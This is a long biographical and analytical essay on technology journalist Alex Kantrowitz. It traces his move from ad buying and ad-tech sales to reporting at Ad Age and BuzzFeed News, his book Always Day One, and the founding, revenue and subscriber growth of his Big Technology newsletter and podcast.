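# Alex Kantrowitz: from advertising and BuzzFeed News to founding Big Technology

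## From selling advertising software to reporting on Twitter and Facebook

Alex Kantrowitz is an American technology journalist and the founder of Big Technology, a newsletter and podcast that covers the largest technology companies and now focuses mainly on artificial intelligence. He started it in 2020, after about five years as a reporter at BuzzFeed News and a couple of years at the marketing trade magazine Advertising Age (Ad Age). He has also been an on-air contributor at the business channel CNBC since July 2020, according to The Org's career profile, *Alex Kantrowitz*. Before becoming a journalist, he bought advertising for a city agency and then sold software to publishers. Nearly everything on record about that period comes from his own accounts. He described it to Chris Roush (2020) in *Q&A*, an interview for the trade site Talking Biz News, and again in 2022 on The Rebooting Show,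 a podcast about the media business.

Two terms from Kantrowitz's first career recur in his early reporting. Ad tech is the software that companies use to buy, sell, place and measure online advertising. Programmatic advertising is the automated buying and selling of those ads. It replaces the older arrangement in which an agency contracts directly with a publisher. A Harvard primer gives the example of Ogilvy & Mather contracting with ESPN.com.

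### From ad buyer to trade reporter

Kantrowitz studied industrial and labor relations at Cornell University, which he told Roush taught him how workplaces work and how much company culture matters. The degree proved more useful when he later wrote a book about the tech giants than in his first job, placing ads for New York City's Economic Development Corporation. The agency ran only print ads when he arrived. He had been going to internet meetups around the city, so he suggested trying a few ads online, and he eventually moved a good part of the budget to LinkedIn, Facebook and Google. He remembers the results as "pretty effective," though there are no figures to check this against.

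On The Rebooting Show, Kantrowitz recalled phoning sellers to reserve ad space, sending them the artwork and then reconciling the bills, which he called "a huge pain in the butt." Programmatic buying was supposed to eliminate much of this work, and he had begun shifting spending to it before he left the agency.

He then joined Operative, which made order management software that publishers used to keep track of the ads they had sold. Kantrowitz spent a year there in sales, making cold calls, and then moved to content marketing. His team wanted a publication that people in the industry would read for its own sake, with no pitch for Operative, so he wrote about programmatic advertising, which he was hearing about at every conference. An executive took him aside and asked why the company was writing about something that threatened to replace it. Kantrowitz remembers thinking that the content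 marketing was not the problem. He concedes that joining Operative was "illogical", because as an ad buyer he was already giving up the process that its software managed.

By then he had seen both sides of the advertising market, and he thought the press was missing big parts of the story. He began writing for Forbes and Fortune in his spare time, enjoyed it much more than making cold calls, and left his job to see whether he could make a living from it.

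By October 2013 he was writing for Ad Age. That month AdExchanger (2013), a daily roundup for the ad tech trade, linked to his article on native advertising, meaning ads that imitate the material around them. He had noticed that the companies updating their systems for Facebook's ad exchange were also building what they needed to trade native ads by automated auction. It was a narrow point, of the kind a former ad buyer could see. IAB (2015), a study by the accounting firm PwC for the industry's trade body, put programmatic advertising revenue for 2014 at $10.1 billion, about a fifth of all internet advertising.

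The large sums moving through automated advertising attracted fraud, which Kantrowitz covered often. In the basic scheme, a fraudster sets up a website, sends it software that imitates human visitors, and collects money from advertisers for ads that no person saw. On June 30, 2014, Ad Age ran his *Ad-Fraud Operation Fools Detection Companies, Nets Millions*, about a scheme that had gone on for months and hit at least 75 advertisers. One admitted to losing more than $1 million a month. Telemetry, a fraud-detection firm, had connected more than 400 sites to the scheme. Security certificates grouped some of these sites with domains that a video company had registered. When Ad Age contacted the company, its chief operating officer said a publishing partner had received the domains as soon as they were created.

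Less than a month later, Kantrowitz wrote about why such schemes come back after someone exposes them. Ad tech firms often did little more than blacklist the bad sites, and a fraudster could get around a blacklist for about $20, the price of a ready-made website and a new domain name. The July article is arguably more useful than the June article about the crime itself, since an advertiser who read it would know what to ask a supplier.

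Kantrowitz published *Inside Google's Secret War Against Ad Fraud* in May 2015, and other trade outlets picked it up immediately, including AdExchanger in *Inside Google's Anti-Fraud Team; The Financial Times Offers New Ad Metric* (2015). Google had let him into the London offices of its anti-fraud team, about 100 people led by Douglas de Jager, whose own anti-fraud firm, Spider.io, Google had bought the year before. It was the first time Google had given outsiders access to the team, according to MarTech's *Google Opens The (Vaultlike) Door To Its Anti-Fraud Team*. During the visit, an engineer named Phil pulled up live traffic showing 100 million ad clicks in ten days, nearly all of them from four internet addresses and one server. The clicks came from an ad verification service, a business that checks whether ads are reaching people. Its software was passing itself off as human, and the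 traffic looked like the work of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

A story that relies on access granted by a company has a built-in weakness. Much of the evidence for how good the team was came from the team itself, and Google, the world's biggest seller of online advertising, needed advertisers to trust it. Concerns about its ad business also went beyond fraud. Dinielli later argued in testimony to the US Senate that Google had come to occupy every layer of the "ad tech stack," the set of functions that match publishers with advertisers, and that there was a strong case that it held an illegal monopoly. To his credit, Kantrowitz included a fact that was awkward for Google. As Business Insider noted in its summary, the fraud engineers had to avoid the company's sales staff, who stood to gain nothing immediately when the engineers removed bad inventory.

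### BuzzFeed News

Kantrowitz moved to BuzzFeed News in San Francisco around 2015, turning down an offer from Brian Morrissey. Morrissey, who now hosts The Rebooting Show, said on the show that Kantrowitz had probably made the right choice. At Ad Age, Kantrowitz had written for people who wanted to know where their marketing money went. BuzzFeed had a different audience, and he told Roush it was less concerned with "nuts-and-bolts earnings" than with how the platforms affected ordinary people's lives.

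Kantrowitz also covered artificial intelligence, as one product among others. In *Facebook's AI Assistant M Is Helpful*, he looked at M, a personal assistant that Facebook had not yet released widely. M offered options but would not take a firm stance on anything controversial. A Facebook spokesperson told him that its job was to answer questions and help people make informed decisions. Kantrowitz thought this caution might leave room for competitors with less to lose. He also pointed out that Facebook ultimately controlled the assistant, since users could program it only within the company's rules. In most cases, AI suggested M's reply and a human then approved it, so the evasive answers are better evidence of what Facebook wanted than of what the software could do by itself.

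Kantrowitz's scoop that drew the most reaction came on the evening of Friday, February 5, 2016. Twitter then showed people the tweets of everyone they followed, newest first. In BuzzFeed News' *Twitter To Introduce Algorithmic Timeline As Soon As Next Week*, he reported that the company was about to introduce a timeline that would reorder tweets according to what an algorithm predicted people most wanted to see. A small group of users had been testing it. He said it was unclear whether Twitter would force the new timeline on everybody or merely offer it, and warned that the platform's most vocal users would probably hate the idea.

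Within a few hours, #RIPTwitter was the top trend on the site, according to MarTech's *#RIPTwitter Trends Over Worries Twitter Will Drop Live Timeline*. The Next Web's *#RIPTwitter?* (2016) advised people to enjoy their weekend, but treated the report as reliable because BuzzFeed had a good record with Twitter scoops. Its first version also included a faked screenshot of the new feed, which the editors had to withdraw. On Saturday afternoon, Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, tweeted, "We never planned to reorder timelines next week," and added that the company was always listening. Fortune (2016) read his statement closely and concluded that some kind of algorithmic filtering was almost certainly coming soon, even though the statement could be read as a flat denial.

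Chapman (2016), in *Twitter lets hot tweets rise to top of timelines*, reported for the news agency AFP that Twitter had launched a feature called "Show me the best tweets first" on Wednesday. When people opened Twitter after time away, they saw tweets chosen by an algorithm at the top and the rest underneath. Both groups ran newest first, and refreshing the page brought back the live feed. The feature was opt-in at launch, but Twitter planned to begin turning it on for users over the following weeks, with a notification. Users could turn it off in the settings.

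The scoop was right about the timing, and Dorsey's tweet, four days before the launch, left a false impression. But BuzzFeed somewhat overstated the change. MPR News' *Twitter tries a new kind of timeline by predicting what may interest you* (2016) quoted Will Oremus of Slate, who called the feature a "quite measured step," a sort of news briefing on top of the timeline that left the timeline itself alone. If that is correct, Dorsey's sentence was literally true, because BuzzFeed's report had used the word "reorder." That defense is narrow, because an algorithm now decided what many people would see first, which was what the users with the hashtag were upset about. Kantrowitz had left open whether the feature would be optional. It was fair to call it optional at Wednesday's launch, but less so afterward, when Twitter planned to turn it on for people unless they opted out.

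Three years later, in July 2019, BuzzFeed News published Kantrowitz's interview with Chris Wetherell, the developer who had led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009 and had come to regret it. Before the button, a person who wanted to pass on a tweet had to copy the text, paste it into a new post, type "RT" and the author's handle, and hit send. That took a few seconds, during which the person had to at least look at the tweet. On this account, the button removed that friction, and people could share tweets without looking at them. Wetherell had joined hoping that retweets would lift voices from underrepresented communities. He recalled that people had asked only two or three times what users would be sharing.

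Wetherell's doubts grew stronger in 2014 with Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry. He watched its participants use retweets to coordinate attacks faster than their targets could answer. "We didn't build a defense for that," he told Kantrowitz. "We only built an offensive conduit." The technologist Andy Baio had counted 316,669 Gamergate tweets over 72 hours and found that about 69% were retweets. Kantrowitz then wrote about Facebook, which added a share button to its mobile app eight days after the 2012 US election, and, drawing partly on his years in ad tech, about the advertisers who help keep such buttons in place. Advertisers who pay to promote a post can count on some free retweets and shares as well. Wetherell said brands would be less inclined to spend money on a platform without the button.

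The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the article suggests. Baio's count shows that retweets carried most of that traffic, but nobody can say how many of those people would have copied and pasted instead. David Rand, who studies misinformation at MIT, offered "some evidence" that people more likely to stop and think are better at telling true from false. That compares kinds of people and doesn't show that slowing everybody down would help. Kantrowitz also wrote, without measurements to support it, that Twitter was largely a convivial place before the retweet and that all hell broke loose after it. Other things changed in those years. According to the article, publications, journalists and politicians had arrived in large numbers, though Kantrowitz held that the lure of going viral drew them.

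The people he interviewed did not agree on a solution either. Dorsey suggested that retweeting with a comment might encourage more thought. Jason Goldman, Twitter's head of product when Wetherell built the button, considered the quote retweet the biggest problem: "It's the dunk mechanism." Wetherell opposed abolishing the button because he thought people would then pay users with large audiences to spread their messages. He preferred to suspend retweeting for audiences that regularly amplify awful posts. Another possibility was a cap like WhatsApp's, which let people forward a message to only five others at a time. Rand proposed requiring people to click on an article before retweeting it.

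One quote from the interview spread well beyond BuzzFeed. Wetherell recalled watching the first Twitter mob use the retweet button and thinking, "We might have just handed a 4-year-old a loaded weapon." The interview's headline, as listed in Longform's *Alex Kantrowitz*, left out "might." BBC's *Twitter's retweet inventor says idea was 'loaded weapon'* called Wetherell the retweet's inventor, although users had been retweeting by hand before he joined Twitter.

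The third big Twitter story, *How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter*, appeared in February 2020. It concerned two well-liked employees who, according to the FBI, had accessed the private information of thousands of users and passed it to the Saudi royal family. Kantrowitz told Roush two months later that, "according to an FBI complaint," an associate of the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman had recruited the employees, and the users were dissidents. He described it as a case the press might have glanced over, and said he had gone back to it to ask who the employees were, what access they had, how Twitter's internal systems allowed it, and what a company could do to stop the next attempt. An FBI complaint is one side's allegation, but the questions about access are worth asking however a court rules, because they apply to any company whose staff can open users' accounts.

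### Symptoms and physiology

In the same interview, Kantrowitz discussed *Always Day One*, his newly published book on the tech giants. He said reporters too often cover "the symptoms," meaning what a company produces or a bit of news about it, and then move on. He had come to prefer covering the "physiology," the internal systems and habits that lead to the news. He argued that a reporter who understands those can much better explain why a company does what it does.

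By that standard, the timeline scoop is a symptom story, because it reported what Twitter was about to release but little about how Twitter had decided to release it. The Wetherell interview is much closer to physiology, since it covers who wanted the button, who built it and which question hardly anyone in the room raised. So is the Saudi story, which looks at who could open what. But the July 2014 article on blacklists would also count as physiology, so his approach had changed less than he suggested while promoting his book. Symptom stories can also be useful. The 2016 report gave Twitter's users a few days' warning and forced the chief executive to answer them in public, which a patient study of the company's culture would not have done.

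Kantrowitz told Roush that working out how a company operates is generally the less rewarding approach, and that reporters "don't get journalism awards" for it.

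## The book Always Day One and the decision to leave BuzzFeed in 2020

In *Always Day One*, Kantrowitz studied how Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft work and why they were still dominant at a stage when most big companies slow down and decline. Companies used to stay on the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, for about 70 years and now average 15, he told the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2021). One good idea no longer sustains a company, so it has to keep finding new ones. The title comes from Amazon, where "Day One" means inventing as a startup would, without worrying about existing products, according to Penguin Random House's summary of the book (2020). "Day Two" is Jeff Bezos's name for the stagnation that ends in a company's death.

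Kantrowitz's proposal was very different from the finished book. He planned four short books in one, on Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Google, and left out Microsoft. He wanted to examine how each company used technology, how it led through a crisis and what defined its culture. He took a year off from BuzzFeed to report and write, and told Roush that the argument came together only at the end of the ninth month, when he realized he had to rewrite the whole thing. The thesis therefore came out of the interviews, which is to its credit. But he had picked the companies because they had succeeded, and you can always find something that successful companies have in common.

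Kantrowitz interviewed about 130 people, from Mark Zuckerberg to hourly workers. Facebook, Google, Amazon and Microsoft arranged some of the interviews, but he says he spoke to more people at each company without its help. To find them, he spent an hour or two a day sending cold messages on LinkedIn, and the vast majority of people ignored him. Apple refused to take part, but he emailed its co-founder Steve Wozniak and interviewed him at a diner in Cupertino.

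Kantrowitz flew to Seattle, Amazon's home city, on a one-way ticket and got his book deal the day after he landed. He told Amazon he wasn't leaving until he had the story. The company let him into its warehouses and arranged an interview with Jeff Wilke, who ran its consumer business. By his count, he spoke to between 20 and 30 current and former employees, a small sample of a workforce of about 600,000, though it may be enough to trace how one program worked.

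### Automation and listening

The argument of *Always Day One* depends on a distinction between idea work, which is anything that goes into building something new, and execution work, which is anything that keeps the existing business running. Kantrowitz argued that most companies spend so much time on execution that they never get around to inventing, and that the tech giants use software to free up some of that time.

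His main example is an Amazon program called Hands off the Wheel. Amazon's vendor managers used to talk by phone with a brand such as Tide to decide how much detergent to order and which warehouses to send it to. Around 2014, the company began handing these decisions to machine learning, using 20 years of its own retail data. Once the algorithms began to predict demand better than the managers did, an "automate" button appeared in the managers' software. Amazon then set targets that sometimes required employees to automate 80% of their activity, and eventually the machines did most of the work. Many suppliers now negotiate with a computer portal instead of a person, Kantrowitz writes in *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from the book.

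Kantrowitz uses the story of Dilip Kumar to show what Amazon did with the time it saved. Kumar ran pricing and promotions, then left to shadow Bezos. By the time he finished, software was taking over his old department. He gathered some people from the retail side and asked what was most annoying about shopping in a store, and they settled on checkout. After rejecting what amounted to a big vending machine, they built Amazon Go, a shop where cameras and sensors track what customers take and Amazon charges them when they walk out.

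Kumar is a poor test of the theory, because someone who had followed Bezos into every meeting was always likely to get an interesting next job. The vendor managers are a better test, and the evidence on them is mixed. Kantrowitz (2022), in *What Happened To Amazon’s Employees After AI Automated Their Work*, wrote that Amazon moved people into inventive new roles instead of firing them en masse. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon’s automation goes white collar* gives a less cheerful account, in which workers saw their jobs becoming marginal and many of them left or found something else in the company. Both can be true, but an employee who quits because software has taken over the job isn't going to invent anything for Amazon. Amazon (2020) promoted an article that Kantrowitz wrote on the subject for Harvard Business Review, under the headline "How Amazon automated work for employees' benefit."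 The company's approval is a reason to want a count of how many people moved and how many left, though it doesn't make the account wrong.

Leadership is the other part of the answer. In a traditional company, an idea has to pass through a chain of managers, any of whom can reject it. Kantrowitz thought the tech giants, apart from Apple, worked more like a team of engineers, where a junior employee can take an idea straight to the top. Their chief executives, he told Roush, were "much more about listening to folks than about telling them what to do." He called this the "Engineer's Mindset" and said in an interview for Skip Prichard's *Use the ‘Always Day One’ Mindset to Power Innovation* that companies without engineers could adopt it too. At Amazon, for instance, which bans PowerPoint, an employee who wants to build something writes a detailed six-page memo for management to review.

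### Would the methods spread?

Kantrowitz believed that the tech giants had too much power. He told Roush that government could regulate them, and he offered the book as another remedy. If business leaders everywhere learned how these companies stayed inventive, more companies would become inventive and compete on more equal terms.

His own examples show how hard this would be. Anyone can copy the six-page memo, but Hands off the Wheel needed two decades of Amazon's sales data, which a competitor can't copy. He also described a Microsoft tool that studied accounts across the company, recommended about 50 actions a day to each salesperson, and learned from which ones led to a sale. Microsoft later built it into Dynamics, its software for managing customers. The method spread, but other companies got it by becoming Microsoft's customers. Kantrowitz seems to have known that this was only a partial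 remedy. He told Software Engineering Daily that giving others access to these systems was probably not "the full story" of how to share the gains more evenly.

In *The art of staying innovative*, a review for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Maniar thought the book's real value was in letting readers compare the five companies' cultures side by side. But Maniar warned that insiders might find it superficial, because it simplified the companies' practices and overlooked senior executives other than the CEO.

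One such insider, who had worked at Google, was harsher. In Retrospect's *review always day one* accused Kantrowitz of believing the great-man myth, and argued that some of the giants' biggest successes had little to do with ideas from lower-level employees. Facebook's leaders ordered its move to mobile, and the company bought Instagram and WhatsApp. Microsoft's turnaround began before it changed its chief executive. The reviewer also felt that parts of the book read like public relations. That last charge is a bit unfair, since the book has a chapter on technology's dark side and also discusses reports of Amazon staff crying at their desks.

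The reviewer's point about Apple is harder to answer. Kantrowitz placed Apple in Day Two, held back by hierarchy and secrecy, and used its HomePod speaker as an example of the problem. Yet Apple had been hugely successful for two decades. If a company can stay on top that long without the Engineer's Mindset, then the mindset isn't necessary, and it's hard to say how much of the other four companies' success it explains. Kantrowitz could reply that Apple's decline was still to come, but that is a forecast, and he set out to explain success that had already happened.

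### Why he left

Penguin published *Always Day One* on April 7, 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic. On The Rebooting Show, Kantrowitz called it the worst time to release a book in more than a century. On May 18 he gave a talk about the book to an empty room, he recalled from the same stage in *Big Technology AI Summit (full)* (2026).

At BuzzFeed, Kantrowitz wasn't getting to write about the subjects in the book, which he considered understandable. But he thought the stories he did get, such as one about whether people could get refunds on canceled vacation rentals, were too small for the biggest health, political and economic crisis of his lifetime. He was writing about COVID misinformation every day and remembered that his early stories had been about how technology would change society. He thought much of the technology press was covering Donald Trump and content moderation in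 a "somewhat frenzied" way, and that he could cover them with a cooler head.

He also wanted his own readers. He told The Business of Business (2021) that BuzzFeed relied heavily on social media algorithms to reach people, whereas a newsletter subscriber gives an email address and stays until they choose to leave. He was also tired of layoffs, and said that every January at BuzzFeed and Ad Age, staff came back from the holidays to an email with the subject line "Difficult decisions."

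Kantrowitz gave this account in November 2022, when the venture was already working, so hindsight may have shaped it. The wish for a direct audience has the best support, because it appears in his launch announcement. He wrote there that he had loved the exchanges with readers of the Tech Giant Update, a newsletter he wrote at BuzzFeed, and had found their replies more useful than the vitriol on Twitter. The part of the announcement quoted in the trade press mentions neither layoffs nor disappointing assignments, though a departing reporter has good reason to be polite. The worry about layoffs was realistic, and it made a salaried job less safe than it sounds. BuzzFeed News cut and furloughed staff in June 2020, according to a tweet from its departing opinion editor cited in *BuzzFeed News opinion editor Gara departs* (Ahmed, 2020). Michigan Public (2020) cited an estimate that nearly 30,000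 media jobs had been lost that year.

Kantrowitz had no business plan. He had written himself a sort of manifesto, with the newsletter service Substack as its third bullet point, and he expected to live mostly on freelance writing. He added a podcast after Brian McCullough, who hosts the daily show Techmeme Ride Home, tweeted that he was looking for hosts. Kantrowitz phoned to ask how the podcast business was, and McCullough said it was great. Kantrowitz also thought that people who would normally avoid an independent reporter might agree to come on a podcast. He didn't think any of it would last more than a couple of months, and he figured he could get a decent marketing job if it fell apart.

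### When Big Technology began

The Business of Business dates the start to May 2020, while Big Technology's *What I’ve Learned In A Year On Substack*, which Kantrowitz published in late July 2021, says "about a year ago." The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they treat several events as one.

- **Departure from BuzzFeed:** about May 25, 2020. Kantrowitz said at the 2026 summit that he left a week after the talk on May 18. He was still at BuzzFeed on April 16, when he spoke to Roush.
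- **First post:** no later than July 9. Kantrowitz remembers announcing his departure and his plans in a post on Substack, which spread quickly and brought him a decent first audience. The exact day is uncertain.
- **Trade-press notice:** July 9. Roush (2020), in *Tech reporter Kantrowitz launches Big Technology*, quoted the announcement at length.
- **Podcast:** August 21, the date of Kantrowitz (2020), in *Introducing the Big Technology Podcast*.

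May is therefore a reasonable date for the decision, and July is the safer date for the publication. Kantrowitz said at the summit that he left BuzzFeed and started Big Technology in the same week, but he was speaking six years later and shortening the story for an audience.

On The Rebooting Show, Kantrowitz said he was the first, then softened this to "I think the first full-time tech reporter" to leave and go independent. The obvious comparison is Casey Newton, who covered social networks for The Verge and was one of the first guests on Kantrowitz's podcast. Newton recalled in Platformer five years later that he quit and launched the newsletter on the same day. *Casey Newton on leaving The Verge for Substack* (Scire, 2020) is dated September 23, so Kantrowitz was about eleven weeks ahead, even counting from the July notice.

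Kantrowitz was ahead of Newton, but not necessarily first. Substack had existed since 2017, and its number of active writers doubled between March and June 2020, so many others might have preceded him. The answer also depends on whether writers from outside newsrooms count, since Ben Thompson, who came from the industry, had been making a living for years from Stratechery, his newsletter on technology and business. Morrissey (2022), in *Big Technology's Alex Kantrowitz on where tech goes next*, called Kantrowitz "one of the early trailblazers," and the dates support little more than that.

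### What he promised readers

Kantrowitz told his first subscribers that he would focus on the five companies in his book. He chose the name Big Technology partly because it echoed Big Government and Big Pharma, fields in which he thought politicians, advertisers and the media played a game behind the scenes. He said he would be "not beholden to narrative, corporate interest, or ideology," and would publish at least one free article a week and add a paid option later.

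In an early version of the newsletter's About page, a letter signed "Alex," Kantrowitz added some working rules. He would cover how the technology world works and "not simply what it does," make lots of calls, and avoid extreme positions. He would also refuse embargoes, in which a company gives reporters news early if they agree to hold it until a set time. The current version, also signed "Alex," keeps these rules and still names the five companies, although the newsletter now centers on AI. It no longer describes the publication as new or mentions a weekly free article and a later paid option.

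Readers can't easily check whether a writer is beholden to a narrative, but they can look at what the writer covers. One of Kantrowitz's scoops from the first year came from an internal memo at the Federal Trade Commission, which had just sued Facebook. The agency was so short of money that it had frozen hiring and had to choose between paying for fewer expert witnesses and bringing fewer cases. Its annual budget was about $330 million, an amount Facebook took in roughly every two days, with revenue of $17 billion a quarter.

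## How Big Technology makes money and reaches its audience

For its first three years, Big Technology was free. Kantrowitz told The Rebooting Show that he believed in keeping as much news free as possible, because he hadn't become a journalist to write for a smaller audience. He also thought a paywall would slow the newsletter's growth. So he turned to advertisers for revenue. He knew them from his earlier jobs, though he hadn't sold anything in about eight years.

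### Advertising, syndication and television

A July 2021 issue of the newsletter had a "headline sponsor," Flatfile, which sells software for importing new customers' data. In the same issue, Big Technology offered ad placements for September and the fourth quarter, promised buyers access to "the tech world's key decision-makers" and gave Kantrowitz's email address for orders. Kantrowitz also wrote that the newsletter's first year had been entirely ad-supported.

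"Entirely" needs some qualification, because he had made two other deals, with OneZero and CNBC, within weeks of starting. Big Technology's *Sitemap* (2020), an index of that year's posts, lists both announcements before a post on the tech giants' congressional hearing of July 29. OneZero, a technology publication on Medium, agreed to run his weekly article. In the part of the announcement that Talking Biz News quoted, Kantrowitz wrote about reaching a broader audience and didn't mention money. The deal may have paid little, or he may have meant only that readers weren't paying yet.

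He later saw syndication as a hedge, since advertising "can be up and down." By autumn 2022 he had added Slate and the Observer and was starting with TheWrap, where his contributor page includes a column on whether AI slop will kill the creator economy. He pitched syndication as a way for publishers to get a reported technology story, needing little or no editing, for a third or a quarter of the usual cost, or even less. He argued that the publications' audiences no longer overlapped much, so a Slate reader probably hadn't seen the piece elsewhere. The arrangement suits someone working alone because he can resell a finished article at a discount with little extra work.

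The order of the 2020 posts is also consistent with The Org's July 2020 start date for the CNBC role. Kantrowitz had appeared on the channel a handful of times and had long wanted to be a network contributor. Contributors discuss the news, sometimes outside their own subject. In a clip on The Rebooting Show, the anchor welcomes "CNBC contributor Big Technology's Alex Kantrowitz," who then talks about the Federal Reserve. He counted the role among his sources of revenue, so CNBC presumably pays him, but he didn't say how much.

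The introduction in that clip may be worth as much as the fee, because it puts the newsletter's name in front of investors and executives. The Org credits Kantrowitz with more than 100 appearances. Being a CNBC contributor also gives his one-person outlet some standing with people who have never heard of it. A June 2026 event listing, Bay Area Science's *Big Technology AI Summit*, still described him as one.

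### The podcast

Advertising also funds the podcast, which began in August 2020 and had reached 150,000 downloads by July 2021. Kantrowitz said a podcast grows "brick by brick," gaining a couple of new listeners a week, but that the people who like it come back almost every time. By autumn 2022 he had joined LinkedIn's podcast network, which he said helped distribute the show and build a community around it.

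Kantrowitz was also posting clips on TikTok, which could show a new account's video to hundreds of thousands of people. He thought the US might ban the app, so he tried to move viewers to YouTube and the podcast.

Big Technology (2026) claimed "millions of downloads annually" on the website for its AI summit. If that means at least two million, the podcast now gets more than 13 times as many downloads in a year as it got in its first eleven months. The LinkedIn arrangement may have ended. Apple's directory listed the podcast under LinkedIn's name in May 2024, but the later listing, *Big Technology Podcast*, has Kantrowitz's name.

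### From 10,000 subscribers to 161,000

The newsletter's growth is easier to follow. Kantrowitz supplied the first two figures, and Big Technology (2023) gave the third in a press release. The others come from Roush's *Kantrowitz expands Big Technology* (2023), Sidestack's *Big Technology* (a page in a directory of Substack newsletters), and Kantrowitz's sign-up page. All but one of the figures are minimums, such as "over 145,000", so the growth rates are approximate.

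| Date | Subscribers | Reported by | Growth since previous figure | Net gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | over 10,000 | Big Technology | | |
| October 2022 | 93,000 | Kantrowitz, on The Rebooting Show | 830% | 5,500 |
| July 2023 | over 135,000 | Big Technology, press release | 45% | 4,700 |
| October 2023 | over 145,000 | Roush | 7% | 3,300 |
| January 2025 | over 154,000 | Sidestack | 6% | 600 |
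| April 2026 | over 161,000 | Kantrowitz, sign-up page | 5% | 500 |

The list grew more than ninefold in the first 15 months of this series. In July 2021, Kantrowitz told The Business of Business that he did no paid promotion and had no secret to growth beyond consistency and quality. Consistency and quality can't explain the jump by themselves, because he was already publishing every week before it.

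The most likely cause is Substack's Recommendations feature, which launched in April 2022. Owens explains in *Substack found its unfair advantage* that a person who signs up for one newsletter sees a page of others that its writer recommends. If Substack has already verified the person's email address, they can subscribe to them all with one click. According to Substack's *turn on your growth engine* (2022), the company's own network brought in about 10% of free sign-ups in January 2022 and 40% by the end of the year. The share was far higher for some writers, including Owens, who got 71% of one month's sign-ups from Recommendations.

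Kantrowitz isn't on record as crediting the recommendation feature, but he did help another writer through it. On The Rebooting Show, Morrissey told him that his recommendation had brought Morrissey's newsletter 1,500 subscribers. Recommendations can't fully explain Big Technology's growth, since Casey Newton's Platformer was on Substack at the same time and grew much more slowly. Nieman Lab quoted Newton's figures for the newsletter's first two anniversaries, 49,000 and just under 75,000, a rise of about half. But the benefit depends on who recommends a newsletter, and some writers were luckier in that than others.

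One-click subscribers may not be keen readers, but Kantrowitz had some evidence that many of his were interested. An issue he had sent less than 24 hours before the interview already had 43,000 views, which he said he would have had to "claw for" at BuzzFeed. Some people may have viewed it more than once, and some views probably came from outside the list, but a list full of uninterested people wouldn't produce that many.

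Since October 2023, when Kantrowitz began charging, the newsletter has gained only about 500 or 600 subscribers a month. He had always expected a paywall to hurt growth, but growth was already slowing before he introduced one, and in late 2022 Substack had cut the number of newsletters it showed new subscribers from seven to three. By its fifth anniversary in 2025, Big Technology named YouTube and ChatGPT as surprising new sources of growth.

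### The decision to charge

The launch announcement in July 2020 promised a paid option "later on." A year later, Kantrowitz wrote that he would add subscriptions in year two and keep running ads. He was astonished that people in media still insisted on choosing between the two. Year two ended without a paid tier.

In autumn 2022, Kantrowitz told Morrissey that he would start charging in January, at $100 a year or $12 a month. Three stories a month would stay free, and paying readers would get extra articles, conference calls with outside experts and, at some level, a WhatsApp group. Morrissey thought the price was much too low and suggested $250, then $200. He said that journalists always undervalue themselves and that a low price hurts other newsletter writers, because a reader who pays $99 for Big Technology will ask why another newsletter costs $250. Kantrowitz still wanted to open with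 a discount.

When Morrissey asked, Kantrowitz said he regretted not having subscriptions from the start. He called it "a very bad business decision" that had "left a lot of money on the table." The one benefit was that he could take most of August off without owing anybody an issue.

Kantrowitz missed the January date too, and launched the paid tier on October 24, 2023, more than three years after he first promised it. In *Looking Back*, Kantrowitz (2024) explained that the newsletter ad market had begun to cool and that he was worried about whether the publication could last. He had hated the idea of asking loyal readers for money, which is probably the best explanation for the missed dates.

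In *Big Technology Is Going Paid With Deeper Coverage and New Features*, Kantrowitz (2023) offered a rather different plan from the one in 2022. Subscribers would get a column about Amazon, expert commentary on the news in The Panel, and the podcast Big Tech War Stories, in which insiders described how they had built well-known products and some that never shipped. Roush reported an introductory price of $90 a year. By January 2025, Sidestack listed it at $80 a year or $8 a month, so the annual price had fallen, against Morrissey's advice.

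The number of paying subscribers looks modest. Sidestack listed "100+," and in spring 2026 Reletter's *Big Technology*, another directory page, listed "hundreds." Taken literally, that is fewer than 1,000 people, or about 0.6% of the list. At $80 each, they would pay less than $80,000 a year before Substack's share. Newton, who had built his business on subscriptions, had thousands of paying readers in 2022 from a list half the size. Directory labels are crude and may be out of date, but the difference is large.

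It's harder to say whether Kantrowitz was right to call the delay a mistake. He said so a year before he had any paying subscribers, so he was guessing at how much he had lost. If so few readers would ever have paid, he lost less than he thought. But the delay may be part of the reason so few did. By 2023 readers had been getting the newsletter free for three years, and many had probably joined by clicking a button on someone else's sign-up page. The timing hurt him either way, because a second source of income is most useful before the first one weakens, and he had already turned to syndication for that reason.

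Big Technology still partly reflects Kantrowitz's belief in free news. Everyone could read an issue from June 2026, except for a subscriber-only link to a private Discord server at the end. The archive is less open, and the anniversary post of July 29, 2021, in which he defended mixing free and paid stories, is now behind the paywall.

### Solo, with help

Kantrowitz told Morrissey in 2022 that he planned to stay solo. An article took him the same effort whether it went to 1,000 people or 100,000, so the business could grow without more staff. He also thought managing was hard and probably not one of his strengths. At first he had said yes to everything, including co-hosting the Google season of the podcast *Land of the Giants*, but he had since learned to turn down outside work.

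Kantrowitz worked solo, but he already had help from people who sold ads, edited the podcast and cut the TikTok videos. He preferred not to tell them what to do, though he would let them know if a video went wrong.

The paid tier changed this more than he had predicted, because subscribers needed something extra to read. Kristi Coulter, an author who had worked at Amazon for years, began a monthly column in October 2023. By 2026, Reletter also listed Marty Swant, a former staff journalist at Digiday, Forbes, Adweek and the Associated Press, and the newsletter came out twice a week. Ranjan Roy, who writes the newsletter Margins, joins Kantrowitz on the podcast's Friday episodes.

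Still, Swant writes for several other publications, and Coulter's job was a single column. This arrangement is closer to a magazine's list of regular freelancers than to a newsroom, so Kantrowitz has kept the part of the plan about not managing people. But he has given up the idea that one writer could fill the publication, and the fifth-anniversary post included "It takes a village" among its lessons.

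### Selling to the industry it covers

Kantrowitz promised readers independence from corporate interests, but technology companies pay for much of the publication. A writer in that position might go easy on an advertiser or skip a story about one, and readers would have no way of knowing.

At first, Kantrowitz covered the five tech giants, while sponsors like Flatfile were much smaller companies. The closest tie to one of the five was with Microsoft, whose subsidiary LinkedIn distributed the podcast through its network. The separation between sponsors and the companies he covers has narrowed as the newsletter has turned to AI, because many potential advertisers now sell AI products.

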